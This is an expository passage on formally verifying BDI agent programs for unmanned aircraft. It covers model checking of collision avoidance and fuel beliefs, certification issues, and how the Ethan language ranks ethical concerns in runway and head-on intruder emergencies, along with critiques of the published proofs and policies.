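To check an agent, the model checker needs a model of the agent's environment. The team's usual environment model consists of the messages that the subsystems might send. For example, it can produce an intruder alert at any time, but it does not contain an intruder with a position and speed. If the sensor can report only whether there is an intruder, this simple model covers every message the sensor could send to the Executive, because the model checker tries both possibilities.

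The first model did not include distances, so it could not show that two aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart. The researchers therefore built a second model in which both aircraft have a speed, heading and map position. They kept the altitude constant and reduced the Executive to the plans it needed for avoiding other aircraft. The property to verify was □¬B separationUnsafe, which means that the Executive never believes the separation is unsafe. In the model, the Executive received this belief whenever the true distance fell below 500 feet, so proving the property would also show that the simulated aircraft stayed at least that far apart.

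The first check covered a single encounter, with a sensor range of 20,000 feet. Webster and colleagues admit that this resembles an ordinary test, but argue that it offers more because the model checker examines every step of the program. They then repeated the check for sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre, and the property held for all 1,001 values. They report that the aircraft came within 944 feet of each other with the shortest sensor range and 1,129 feet with the longest.

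When the team ran the same encounter in the flight simulator with a range of 20,000 feet, the closest distance was 820 feet, 309 feet less than in the model. One reason was that the modelled aircraft changed its heading by 10.6 degrees instantly, whereas the simulated aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second and needed about 13 seconds. Adding the turning rate to the model reduced its closest distance to 929 feet. The team then checked the property again for all the sensor ranges, and it still held.

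The corrected model still overestimates the distance by 109 feet, which makes the encounter look safer than it is. The margin is probably large enough to absorb this error. In the first model, cutting the sensor's range to 16,700 feet reduced the separation by 185 feet. If the separation in the simulator shrank by the same amount, the closest distance would fall from 820 to about 635 feet, which is still legal. As a rough estimate, extending the same trend suggests that the aircraft would break the 500-foot limit if the sensor's range were below about 14,300 feet.

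The formal verification also covers only encounters with a single intruder that flies straight towards VEC123 at a constant altitude and that the sensor always detects once it is in range. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic model makes it possible to check rules about physical quantities but may leave out situations that a simple list of sensor messages would include. They suggest using several models at different levels of detail, and varying the sensor range and the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, although each extra variable makes the search longer.

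### The fuel level that stayed behind

Model checking also found a fault that the simulated flights had missed. When the fuel subsystem reports, the Executive adds a belief such as fuel(level, 200, 2), which means that the second report gave the level as 200 litres. The Executive should delete this belief after using it. Otherwise the next report will leave it with two fuel levels, and it might use the wrong one to approve a route that the aircraft does not have enough fuel to fly.

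The team expressed the requirement as □(B fuel(level, L, N) → ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N)), which means that whenever the Executive has a belief about its fuel level, it must eventually lose that belief. The model checker found a violation after 28 states and less than six minutes. The researchers reran it with the agent's beliefs printed and saw that VEC123 had landed at Sumburgh airport and reached the ramp still holding a fuel belief.

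They then read through the plans. The Executive received a fuel report before taxiing out, before the approach and before taxiing in. It deleted the resulting belief after the last two reports, but not after it had used the first to plan its route. The team added the missing deed, −fuel(level, F, N), to the relevant plan. The next check took nearly two hours, covered 365 states and found no error.

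The simulated flights had not revealed the fault because VEC123 always had enough fuel, so it made no difference which number the Executive used. The fault would have mattered only on the rare flight that was short of fuel, when a wrong number is most dangerous.

The example also shows that a list of properties can have gaps. The properties about checking fuel before each stage require the Executive to have a belief about the fuel level, but they don't require it to have only one such belief, or the belief to be correct. The checker found the fault because someone had written a separate property about deleting old beliefs.

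### What a regulator could use

*Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations. Standards, usually written by panels of experts, explain how to demonstrate compliance. The maker of a crewed aircraft does not have to get the pilot certified, but it would have to get a program certified if the program made the pilot's decisions. British guidance from 2010 required an unmanned aircraft to be at least as safe as a crewed one, behave equivalently, and fit in with other aircraft and air traffic control without special treatment.

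The work on VEC123 could supply part of that evidence. A manufacturer could present the list of properties, the results from the model checker, and the comparisons with the flight simulator. Even someone who distrusts the proofs can use the properties to see exactly what the manufacturer claims about the program's decisions. But Webster and colleagues say obeying the Rules of the Air is not enough for certification. The manufacturer would also need evidence about the sensors, the route planner and the flight controls, since the proofs assume all of these work.

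Webster and colleagues say that the model checker, AJPF, would also have to pass a rigorous assessment called tool qualification before a regulator could accept its results. The aviation industry was becoming more open to formal methods at the time. Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) described planned guidance on certifying airborne software using formal methods "for credit", which means counting a proof towards approval. The industry body RTCA published the supplement in December 2011.

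Approving the software would not have been enough to allow an aircraft to fly without a pilot. In 2011, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, called a remote pilot essential for any unmanned aircraft operating near other civil aircraft. Dubot reports that ICAO expected only remotely piloted aircraft to join the international aviation system in the foreseeable future. He also cites an estimate that 30% of the existing regulations for crewed aircraft applied unchanged to unmanned aircraft, 54% might apply or need revision, and 16% did not apply.

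Webster and colleagues describe a deadlock in this period. Manufacturers wanted regulations before investing in autonomous aircraft, while regulators were reluctant to regulate aircraft that nobody was yet flying routinely in shared airspace. The team accepted the requirement for a pilot and assumed that one could always take control of VEC123. But they argued that a remotely piloted aircraft still needs a decision-making program, because it becomes fully autonomous whenever it loses its radio link. This is a strong argument for certifying such programs even where the law requires a pilot. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues found that most standards still contained little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty.

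Dubot also drafted eight rules for autonomous aircraft, in order of priority. Avoiding injury to people comes before obeying authorised personnel such as air traffic controllers, which comes before protecting the aircraft and other property. VEC123's Executive has no such ordering, so its programmers had to foresee each conflict between rules and settle it in advance. In 2011 they found that the rule that aircraft normally turn left near an aerodrome conflicts with the rule that an aircraft turns right when it meets another head-on. They added an exception to the formula for left turns, so that it does not apply when something is approaching.

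## Brake failure on the runway and the ranking of ethical concerns

In 2013, Dennis and colleagues extended Gwendolen into Ethan, a language for BDI agents in which the programmer lists ethical concerns and ranks them by how grave it is to violate each one. VEC123's Executive had no such ranking. When an emergency leaves an Ethan agent without a usable plan, the agent gets new plans from another program and compares them by the concerns they would violate.

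The team tested Ethan on three emergencies based on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the first, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, runway lights stand on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The unmanned aircraft can turn left, turn right or carry straight on, and each choice could damage something or injure somebody.

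### From general concerns to a ranked list

Moral philosophers use the term "formal concern" for a concern that applies in almost any situation, such as "do not harm people." Dennis and her co-authors assumed that the aircraft operates only in civilian settings, and chose four formal concerns as examples. From most to least serious to violate, they are: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, and do not damage property.

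A formal concern doesn't specify which outcomes would violate it at a given moment. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The designers therefore turn formal concerns into substantive concerns, written E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, φ is an observable outcome that would breach a formal concern in that context, and i is the rank. Ranks are whole numbers starting at 1, and higher ranks mean more serious violations. For example, E(lineup, collision with a person, 3) means that hitting a person while lining up is a rank 3 violation.

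The ethical policy for a context consists of its substantive concerns in order of rank. In the prototype, each flight phase is one context, and the aircraft is in only one phase at a time. This is the policy for lining up:

| Rank | Substantive concern | Formal concern it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Do not collide with manned aircraft | Do not harm people |
| 3 | Do not collide with people | Do not harm people |
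| 2 | Do not collide with airport hardware | Do not damage property |
| 1 | Do not damage own aircraft | Do not damage the aircraft itself |

The top two concerns both come from the concern about harming people, so the general policy does not determine which is more serious. The designers had to rank them, and presumably put the manned aircraft first because it may have several people on board. If the unmanned aircraft cannot turn left, it will therefore turn towards the member of staff to avoid the manned aircraft. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher used these two safety concerns to illustrate that nobody has a good account of when designers should treat two dangers as separate concerns.

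Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, attribute the idea of a list of duties to the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross thought that no absolute moral theory was possible and instead proposed a set of prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, preventing harm and being just. A prima facie duty is binding unless it conflicts with a weightier one. Ross left much of the weighing to judgement in each case, whereas Ethan's designers have to weigh the duties before the flight, although they can do so separately for each context.

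### How the agent compares two plans

Ethan first compares two plans at the highest rank. If one plan violates fewer concerns of that rank, it is more ethical. If they violate the same number, the agent moves down one rank and compares again. Two plans that are equal at every rank are equally ethical.

In symbols, let n<sub>k</sub>(p) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p violates. Then p is more ethical than q, written p ≻ q, under this condition:

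p ≻ q ⇔ for some rank i, n<sub>i</sub>(p) < n<sub>i</sub>(q), and n<sub>k</sub>(p) = n<sub>k</sub>(q) for every k > i

The order works like alphabetical order, where the first letter that differs determines which word comes first. One violation of rank 3 is therefore worse than any number of violations of ranks 1 and 2. A plan that violates nothing is better than any plan that violates something.

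When the brakes fail, the agent has these options:

| Option | Concerns it risks violating | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, airport hardware | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, people | 1, 3 |
| Straight on | Manned aircraft | 4 |

At rank 4, going straight on has one violation and the two turns have none, so straight on is the worst option. At rank 3, turning right has one violation and turning left has none. The agent therefore turns left and doesn't need to compare the plans at ranks 2 and 1.

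Dennis and colleagues summarise their method as favouring the plans that violate the fewest concerns, "both in number and in gravity". This phrase leaves open whether number or gravity takes priority. In the runway case, going straight on violates only one concern while each turn violates two, so an agent that counted violations before considering their ranks would run into the manned aircraft.

Adding up the ranks would also lead to the left turn, with a total of 3. But turning right and going straight on would both score 4, so the agent would be indifferent between endangering the member of staff and endangering the people in the other aircraft, whereas under Ethan's order it prefers one to the other.

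Later summaries of the order do not all agree with the original. Suppose one plan endangers the manned aircraft and the member of staff (ranks 4 and 3), and another endangers the manned aircraft, the lights and the unmanned aircraft itself (ranks 4, 2 and 1). Under the 2013 order, the second plan is better because it does not endanger the member of staff. In the summary by Dennis and Slavkovik, when two plans violate concerns of the same priority, the agent prefers the plan with the fewest violations. If "the same priority" refers to the highest-ranked concern each plan violates, the agent would choose the first plan, because it violates two concerns rather than three.

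*Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of slides by Dennis (2023), avoids this result. It ignores the concerns that both plans violate and compares each plan's worst remaining concern, which is rank 3 for the first plan and rank 2 for the second. This matches the 2013 order whenever each concern has its own rank. The differences are small, but an aircraft programmed from the wrong summary would make different decisions.

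### Why the concerns are soft constraints

If the ethical concerns on the runway were hard constraints, they would rule out every plan, because each option violates at least one. Withholding the action, as Arkin's governor does, would not help, because an aircraft rolling without brakes would then continue straight ahead, which is ethically the most serious of its three options.

Ethan judges going straight on in the same way as any other option, even though it requires no new action. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher made this explicit by restating the definition of an ethical principle so that the agent considers it unethical "to allow or cause" the bad outcome. Some moral philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it, but a designer who wanted Ethan to draw that distinction would have to write the two into the policy as separate concerns.

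Ghosh and Smith apply hard constraints in a similar setting in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025). In their scenario, adapted from the Ethan team's work, an unmanned aircraft has to get past obstacles at an airport and take off. They label its actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For example, the aircraft must not turn right after 100 feet if it would meet an obstacle there. Their algorithm replaces each step that involves a forbidden action with a loop that keeps the aircraft in its current state. A model checker then searches for a path to take-off.

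The method is well suited to finding a clear path when one exists, and it is fast. With 40 obstacles, the model checker answered each of the researchers' six queries within 116 milliseconds. But the loop represents a stopped aircraft, and an aircraft with failed brakes cannot stop. Deleting the forbidden steps would therefore remove dangerous options from the model that the aircraft would still face on the runway.

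In philosophy, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only once another duty has been broken. For example, a pilot must not hit the runway lights, but a pilot who does hit them must report it. Dennis and colleagues point out that their ranked concerns resemble a chain of such obligations, except that all the concerns for a context are in force at the same time. The damage to the aircraft counts against turning left from the start, and it would still count if the aircraft had to hit the lights.

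Other BDI researchers represent ethical and social requirements as norms, which are usually obligations, permissions and prohibitions. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) describes an extension called ν-BDI, in which each norm has a condition that activates it and another that ends it. In the paper's flood example, a rule forbids agents to evacuate people into an unsafe area. If area 2 becomes unsafe, the program creates a specific prohibition on evacuating people there, and removes it when area 2 is safe again. This resembles the step from a formal concern to a substantive one, except that ν-BDI does it automatically as it runs and Ethan's designers do it by hand.

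A ν-BDI agent's norms are also soft in this sense, but the agent may violate one because doing so brings a higher utility, a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. A valuable enough goal can therefore outweigh a prohibition. Ethan compares plans that all serve the same goal, and only by the concerns they violate, so an urgent delivery cannot make it more acceptable to hit a person. This design also means that Ethan cannot represent a positive duty, such as the obligation in the flood example to send emergency services to an area at high risk, unless the designer rewrites it as an outcome to avoid.

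### Where the new plans come from

Dennis and colleagues assume that the agent's ordinary plans are ethical by default, because they have already been verified to follow the Rules of the Air. The agent begins ethical reasoning only when it has no plan available or has tried one without success. Until then, an Ethan agent behaves much like a Gwendolen agent.

The runway program has three ordinary plans for the goal missionComplete. One polls the vehicle's sensors, another requests the regular take-off routes, and a third follows a route once the agent has one. The last two require the agent to believe that all is well. When the agent learns that the brakes have failed, it loses this belief, so neither plan applies. The first plan doesn't apply either, because the agent has already polled the sensors.

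Where a Gwendolen agent would keep searching in vain, an Ethan agent sends a request to an external planner, a separate program that can generate plans. The request contains the agent's current goal and a list of the concerns that apply in the current context. The planner returns new plans, each marked with the concerns it risks violating. This is the one that the agent chooses:

`+!missionComplete : {B brakesCompleteFailure} <- enactRoute(turn_left); [φ1, φ2]`

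The part before the square brackets is an ordinary Gwendolen plan, and the brackets contain the planner's annotation. In this scenario, φ1 is the concern about the aircraft and φ2 the concern about airport hardware. The agent adds the new plans to its library, compares them, and carries out the most ethical one.

The plans for turning left, turning right and going straight on have the same trigger and guard, so all three apply. The left turn is also first on the printed list, and a Gwendolen agent takes the first applicable plan, so it would have turned left even without ethical reasoning. The runway example therefore illustrates how the ranking works but is weak evidence that the program uses it correctly. The team's model checking, described in the next section, provides better evidence.

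Ethan also records each plan it has used, along with an identifier, the values of the variables, and the goal the plan was meant to achieve. It then excludes the plan from later choices for the same goal, which prevents the agent from repeating a manoeuvre that has already failed. A program with only one plan for avoiding a collision would repeat the same manoeuvre.

The same mechanism could be dangerous on the runway. The left turn serves the goal of completing the mission, but an aircraft that has left the runway and hit the lights has not completed it. If this is an achieve goal, as it was in VEC123's program, the agent will find that the goal is still unmet, exclude the left turn, and move on to the next most ethical plan, which is to turn right. The published code is abridged, and the full program may drop the goal at this point. A designer could avoid the problem by giving the agent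 a new goal in an emergency, such as coming to rest safely.

### What the planner knows

The planner receives the concerns but not their ranks. Dennis and colleagues considered sending it the whole ethical policy and having it return only the best plan. They decided against this because it would reveal the aircraft's policy to the planner, which they thought might be undesirable in some cases. Comparing the plans inside the agent also allows a model checker to examine the comparison.

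The privacy is limited, however, because the planner can work out part of the policy if it can observe which plan the aircraft carries out. For example, if the aircraft turns left rather than right, the planner can infer that the policy ranks people above runway lights.

Withholding the ranks from the planner may also lead to worse options. A planner that has the ranks can concentrate on finding routes that avoid the gravest outcomes. Without them, it might produce several routes that spare the lights but all endanger people. The agent would then choose the best of these routes, even though a better one might exist.

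For the prototype, the team wrote a small program for each scenario that returned a fixed set of plans, rather than building a general planner. The researchers therefore supplied both the options and the predicted consequences, much as Arkin's group supplied the facts about its targets, and the prototype did not test how well a planner searches. The team suggests that a real system could use an existing route planner.

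This leaves out a large part of the problem. To annotate the right turn, a real planner would have to detect the member of staff, predict where that person and the aircraft will be in a few seconds, and recognise a possible collision. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis about agents that learn to follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) argues that systems which reason from explicit norms often struggle when the consequences of an action are unclear and when every option breaks a rule. Ethan's ranking deals with the second difficulty, but Ethan depends entirely on the planner for the first.

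The annotations in the runway scenario are incomplete. There are lights on both sides of the runway, but only the left turn is annotated with the concern about airport hardware. Going straight on is not annotated with the concern about the unmanned aircraft's own safety, although a collision with the manned aircraft would almost certainly damage both. With these omissions corrected, the right turn has ranks 1, 2 and 3, going straight on has ranks 1 and 4, and the left turn is still the best option. But the agent cannot detect such omissions. If the planner had not detected the member of staff, the right turn would have had only rank 1, and the agent would have chosen it.

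### Errors in the published policy

The paper on Ethan contains several slips, and some of them would change the agent's behaviour if a programmer copied them. The most serious concerns the ranks on the runway. The description of the scenario gives rank 1 to damaging the aircraft itself and rank 4 to hitting a manned aircraft. The printed program reverses this:

| Concern | Rank in the description | Rank in the program |
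|---|---|---|
| Own aircraft | 1 | 4 |
| Airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| People | 3 | 2 |
| Manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

The program assigns ranks 4 and 3 to the left turn, 4 and 2 to the right turn, and only 1 to going straight on. Under the rule that a higher rank is graver, the agent would therefore go straight towards the manned aircraft. The programmers did not treat 1 as the gravest rank in both programs, because the program for the second scenario, printed beside this one, gives the highest number to the gravest concern. The same rule for choosing plans therefore cannot handle both programs correctly. Since the team reports that the aircraft turned left, the error may exist only in the printed version.

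The definition of the plan order also contains an error. Plans p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> violate the sets of concerns S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub>, and p<sub>1</sub> is more ethical than p<sub>2</sub> if either of two conditions holds. As printed, the first condition requires S<sub>2</sub> to contain a concern that outranks every concern in S<sub>2</sub>, which is impossible because no concern can outrank itself. The second S<sub>2</sub> should clearly be S<sub>1</sub>, so that the condition holds when the worst violation in p<sub>2</sub> is graver than any in p<sub>1</sub>.

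This slip is harmless on the runway, because the second condition alone produces the right order. That condition requires p<sub>1</sub> to violate fewer concerns of some rank i, and each concern it violates above that rank to correspond to "exactly one" concern of the same rank in S<sub>2</sub>. The wording works when each concern has its own rank, but it can fail when several share one. Suppose one plan violates two concerns of rank 3, and another violates one of rank 3 and one of rank 2. Read literally, the second condition makes each plan more ethical than the other. The formula given earlier avoids this by requiring equal numbers of violations at every higher rank.

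The runway policy also contradicts the general policy it is supposed to refine. The general policy ranks damage to the aircraft as more serious than damage to property, but the runway policy ranks it as less serious than damage to airport hardware. The conflict doesn't affect the choice among the scenario's three options, because the left turn violates both concerns and is the best option under either ranking. It would matter if the aircraft had to choose between rolling into a ditch, which would damage only the aircraft, and brushing against a row of lights, which would damage only the lights. The aircraft should hit the lights under the general policy but roll into the ditch under the runway policy.

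The change may be justified. Broken runway lights could endanger other aircraft, for example, while damage to an unmanned aircraft mainly affects its owner. But Dennis and colleagues don't give a reason. The prototype cannot detect the contradiction because it stores only the substantive concerns, not their links to the formal ones. If it stored those links, a simple check could warn the designers whenever a context reverses the general order, and they could correct the ranks or explain the exception.

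### All is well unless someone reports otherwise

The agent's ethical reasoning starts only if it finds out that something is wrong. In the runway program, this depends on a single rule:

`B all_well :- ~B brakesCompleteFailure;`

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `~` means "not". Under the closed-world assumption, the agent believes that all is well unless it believes that the brakes have failed completely.

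Suppose the brakes fail and the sensor is also broken. The agent never acquires the belief brakesCompleteFailure, so it follows its take-off route without contacting the planner or comparing ethical concerns. The unmanned aircraft may then hit the manned one, even though its policy ranks this as the worst outcome. Proofs about the agent's choices would remain valid, as they would if VEC123's sensor failed to send an alert.

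The rule also misses less extreme faults. An aircraft that has lost half its braking power has not suffered a complete failure, so under the rule all is still well. The same is true if the steering jams or the engine catches fire, at least in the abridged program, because only complete brake failure can make the rule fail.

The plan that polls the sensors has a smaller gap. Its deeds are `+polled(veh), poll(veh)`, so the agent records that it has polled the vehicle before it does so. Unless `poll(veh)` makes the agent wait for an answer, the agent will briefly believe both that it has polled the vehicle and that all is well, although no sensor has reported anything. During that time, the plan for requesting take-off routes already applies.

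A more cautious rule would require positive evidence:

`B all_well :- B brakesWorking;`

The agent would now need a report that the brakes work, and the programmer would have to make it delete old reports so that it doesn't rely on one from before the failure. If the sensor stopped reporting, the agent would no longer believe that the brakes work. With no ordinary plan available, it would turn to the emergency planner, which might return only routes that leave the runway. An aircraft with working brakes but a faulty sensor could therefore drive into the lights.

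The agent therefore needs to distinguish between working brakes, failed brakes, and brakes whose condition is unknown. In the third case, it should first test the brakes or ask for another reading, if there is time. Gwendolen already allows this, since a programmer can write an explicit belief such as brakes(unknown) and a plan that responds to it, as Webster and his co-authors did for an unknown flight phase.

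## An intruder aircraft that does not give way and what was proved

In Ethan's second scenario, the unmanned aircraft is cruising through civil airspace when another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require both to turn right. The unmanned aircraft does so, but the other one keeps coming. Dennis and colleagues suggest that its pilot might be malicious, or new and badly trained. In either case, the agent has to detect that the lawful manoeuvre has failed, get other options from the planner, and choose one as the aircraft get closer.

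The team reports a formal proof for this scenario but not for their other two. The proof covers less than they claim when they summarize it.

### How the agent notices that a turn has failed

The agent has one ordinary plan for avoiding a collision:

`+!avoid_collision : {B flightPhase(eAvoid), ~B route(eAvoid, Route)} <- plan(reqEmergRoute, turnRight), *route(eAvoid, R), enactRoute(R), wait;`

The phase eAvoid is emergency avoidance. The first deed requests a route that turns right, and the asterisk suspends the intention until the agent believes it has that route. The agent then flies it. The last deed, `wait`, suspends the intention for a set time so that the turn can take effect.

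A belief rule determines whether the turn has worked:

`B avoid_collision :- ~B das(intruder, headOn);`

Here das is the detect-and-avoid sensor. The agent believes it has avoided the collision if it does not believe that an intruder is approaching head-on. If the intruder is still there after the wait, the goal is unmet. Ethan has already recorded the right turn as tried, and the agent has only plans that obey the Rules of the Air, so no untried plan is left and the agent calls the planner.

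This test works without a theory of what the intruder is doing, but it depends on the closed-world assumption. The belief about the intruder disappears when the danger has passed, but it could also disappear because the sensor no longer detects the intruder. In both cases the agent concludes that it has avoided the collision and resumes cruising.

Excluding the right turn also has a drawback. An erratic pilot who blocks one right turn may leave room for another a few seconds later, but the agent cannot repeat the plan for the same goal.

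### The three new plans

Four ethical concerns apply during emergency avoidance. Breaking the rule about turning right (φ1) and breaking the 500-foot rule (φ2) both have rank 2. Colliding with objects on the ground (φ3) has rank 3, and colliding with an aircraft (φ4) has rank 4. The planner returns these plans, in this order:

| Plan | Concerns it risks violating | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | φ1 | 2 |
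| Emergency landing | φ2, φ3, φ4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Return to base | φ4 | 4 |

Turning left is the most ethical plan because it is the only one with no violation of rank 4. The other two are equal at rank 4, but the emergency landing also has a violation of rank 3, so returning to base is better.

The agent turns left first. The intruder matches the change of course, so this plan fails too. The agent then returns to base, which works. This run is better evidence for the ranking than the runway scenario was, because an agent that took the plans in list order would have tried the emergency landing second.

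### What the waiting costs

Dennis and colleagues do not say how long the agent waits before it declares a plan a failure. The agent abandons a turn that was about to work if the wait is too short, and uses up distance it needs for the next attempt if the wait is too long.

A rough calculation with figures from VEC123 shows how little time the agent may have. That aircraft's sensor had a range of 20,000 feet, and in the flight simulator it took about 13 seconds to turn 10.6 degrees. Suppose both aircraft fly at 100 knots. They approach each other at about 338 feet per second and meet after 59 seconds. If the agent waits only for the right turn to finish, 13 seconds have passed. Turning equally far to the left of the original course then takes 26 seconds, because the aircraft must first undo the right turn. When the agent heads for base, the two aircraft are about 6,800 feet apart and would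 meet in about 20 seconds.

If each aircraft flies at 200 knots, they meet after 30 seconds, in the middle of the left turn. A pilot would turn harder than this in an emergency, so the exact numbers matter little. But each failed attempt takes time, and the agent's most ethical plan may not be the best one to try if there is time for only one.

The agent could decide sooner if it had better percepts. At present it perceives only whether the alert is on. If it also perceived whether the predicted passing distance was growing or shrinking, it could judge a turn before the turn was complete.

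Another problem is that none of the planner's three plans, at least as printed, contains `wait`. Unless the deed that flies the route takes time to finish, the agent will order the left turn, find the intruder still ahead a moment later, and order the return to base.

### Making the choice visible to the model checker

AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen programs, can check statements about what an agent believes. Its property language had no way to refer to ethical concerns or to the plans an agent had rejected. The team therefore changed Ethan so that it records its own plan selection as beliefs:

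- `applicable(P)`: plan P applies in the current situation.
- `already_tried(P)`: the agent has tried P for the current goal.
- `ethics_of(P, Eth)`: P risks violating the concern Eth.
- `concern(Eth)`: the plan that the agent has now selected risks violating Eth.

A set of rules uses these beliefs to derive `others_violate(L)`, which means that every applicable plan the agent has not yet tried violates at least one concern in the list L. The rules search for an untried plan that violates none of these concerns, and `others_violate(L)` holds if the search fails. It therefore also holds when no untried plans remain.

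Dennis and colleagues call this arrangement undesirable because beliefs that exist only for verification can affect how the program runs. If the developers delete them before flight, the aircraft runs a slightly different program from the one they checked. Extending AJPF's property language would be cleaner, but the team considered that outside the scope of the work.

### The four properties in plain words

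The team verified four properties. The last one reads:

□(B concern(φ4) → B others_violate([φ4]))

It means that whenever the agent selects a plan that risks a collision with an aircraft, every untried plan carries that risk too. The other three have the same form:

| If the selected plan risks... | ...every untried plan must risk at least one of these |
|---|---|
| breaking the turn-right rule (φ1) | any of the four concerns |
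| breaking the 500-foot rule (φ2) | φ2, φ3, φ4 |
| hitting objects on the ground (φ3) | φ3, φ4 |
| hitting an aircraft (φ4) | φ4 |

So the agent may break the turn-right rule only if it has no untried plan that is free of violations.

The property for φ2 does not quite match the policy. The two rules of the air have the same rank, so a plan that breaks only one of them is as ethical as a plan that breaks only the other. The list for φ2 leaves out φ1, however, so the property would forbid the agent from breaking the 500-foot rule whenever it could break the turn-right rule instead. This makes no difference here, because the only plan that violates φ2 also violates more serious concerns.

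For the check, the team let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so any plan might succeed or fail. AJPF found no violation. It explored 54 states for each property and took 21 to 25 seconds on an iMac with 4 GB of memory.

### An order of plans that the properties would allow

Dennis and colleagues first describe the result accurately, which is that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every other available plan violates one at least as severe. In their summary, they make the stronger claim that the prototype acts unethically only if its remaining options are "even less ethical", which the four properties do not establish.

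Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent chooses the emergency landing before the return to base. Under the policy, this is a mistake. The emergency landing violates φ2, φ3 and φ4, so three of the properties apply. The only untried plan is the return to base, which violates φ4. Since φ4 is on all three lists, all three properties hold. The property for φ1 held earlier, when the agent turned left, because both remaining plans violated something. The model checker would therefore report no error.

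The reason is that `others_violate` checks only whether each untried plan violates something grave enough. It does not count violations or check what else the chosen plan violates. An agent could try the three plans in six orders. The properties rule out four of them but allow both orders that begin with the left turn.

A fifth property, written with the beliefs that the team had already added, would close this gap:

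□((B concern(φ3) ∧ B concern(φ4)) → B others_violate([φ3]))

If the selected plan risks hitting both an aircraft and something on the ground, every untried plan must also risk hitting something on the ground. Choosing an emergency landing early breaks this property, because the return to base is still untried and does not violate φ3, but choosing it as the last resort satisfies the property, because no untried plan is left.

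With more concerns, the developers would need a formula like this for many combinations, and the formulas would have to count concerns that share a rank. A more general property would compare whole plans and require that the agent never selects one while it believes that an untried plan is more ethical. That comparison should be written separately from the one in Ethan, because an error in a shared comparison would affect both the choice and the check. Dennis and colleagues say that further, similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option, but they do not print any.

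In the team's own run, the prototype returned to base, as the policy requires. The gap is in the proof, and it does not show that the prototype chooses badly.

### What the proof takes from the planner and the sensor

The proof also assumes that the planner has annotated its plans correctly, and the annotation on the left turn is doubtful. If the other pilot belatedly obeys the Rules of the Air and turns right, an unmanned aircraft that turns left will move to the same side, and the two may collide. The planner marks the left turn only as a breach of the turn-right rule. If it added φ4, the left turn would have ranks 2 and 4, and returning to base, which has only rank 4, would become the best plan. This one annotation therefore determines which plan the aircraft tries first, but the four properties hold for the agent's ranking with or without it.

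The properties also consider only the plans that apply. The printed program never deletes its belief that it has an avoidance route, although the full program, or the environment that supplies the route, may do so. If the belief survives the encounter and another intruder appears later, the guard of the right turn will fail, and the agent will go straight to the planner's options, the best of which is an unlawful left turn. All four properties would still hold despite this fault, which resembles VEC123's leftover fuel level.

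Because the modelled intruder comes and goes at random, the proof shows that the agent's choice is right by its own policy whatever the sensor reports. But as in VEC123's simpler model, the intruder has no position or speed, and turning away does not make it more likely to vanish. The proof therefore cannot show that the aircraft avoids a collision, or that a reported intruder exists. Luckcuck calls the difference between the designers' models of the environment and the real world the "reality gap", and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying such systems.

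In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher propose verifying the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the components that supply its evidence. This separation is sensible, but for Ethan the second task is probably larger, because it would require showing that a real planner marks every route that endangers an aircraft. Even a complete proof of both parts would not show whether the policy itself is right.

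### Why the number of states multiplies

The check needed only 54 states because the agent had three fixed plans with fixed annotations and a single alert that was either on or off. A real planner could return different plans in every emergency, so the developers would want a proof that covers any plans it might send.

With four concerns, a plan can violate any of 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 sets of concerns, including the empty set. The number of ways to annotate a list of plans is then

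(2<sup>concerns</sup>)<sup>plans</sup>

For three plans this gives 16<sup>3</sup> = 4,096 cases, and for five plans 16<sup>5</sup> = 1,048,576. Six concerns and three plans give 64<sup>3</sup> = 262,144. Within each case, the model checker must also explore which plans succeed, and more sensors would multiply the combinations of percepts. Many of the cases are equivalent, since listing the same plans in another order should not change the most ethical choice, so careful developers can reduce the number they check. Dennis and colleagues leave open how well their approach scales.

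*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives theoretical results on the same question. It studies a logic for what BDI agents can bring about with their plans, and proves that checking a formula takes at most exponential time in the number of agents and goals. Under one interpretation of goals that the paper gives, the time remains polynomial. For a single aircraft, the number of goals may matter less than the variety of plans and percepts.

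Model checking may not be the best way to verify how Ethan compares plans. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes a safety architecture for robots, combines model checking with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification in every possible execution. Ethan compares two plans with a short function, so developers could plausibly prove once that it picks a best plan from any list, and use the model checker for the rest of the agent.

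### Faster ways to check a BDI program

AJPF is slow for a model checker because it runs the actual program. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite an earlier comparison in which one property took 65 seconds to verify in SPIN, a conventional model checker, and nine hours in AJPF, about 500 times as long. They add that AJPF explores the whole state space again for every property.

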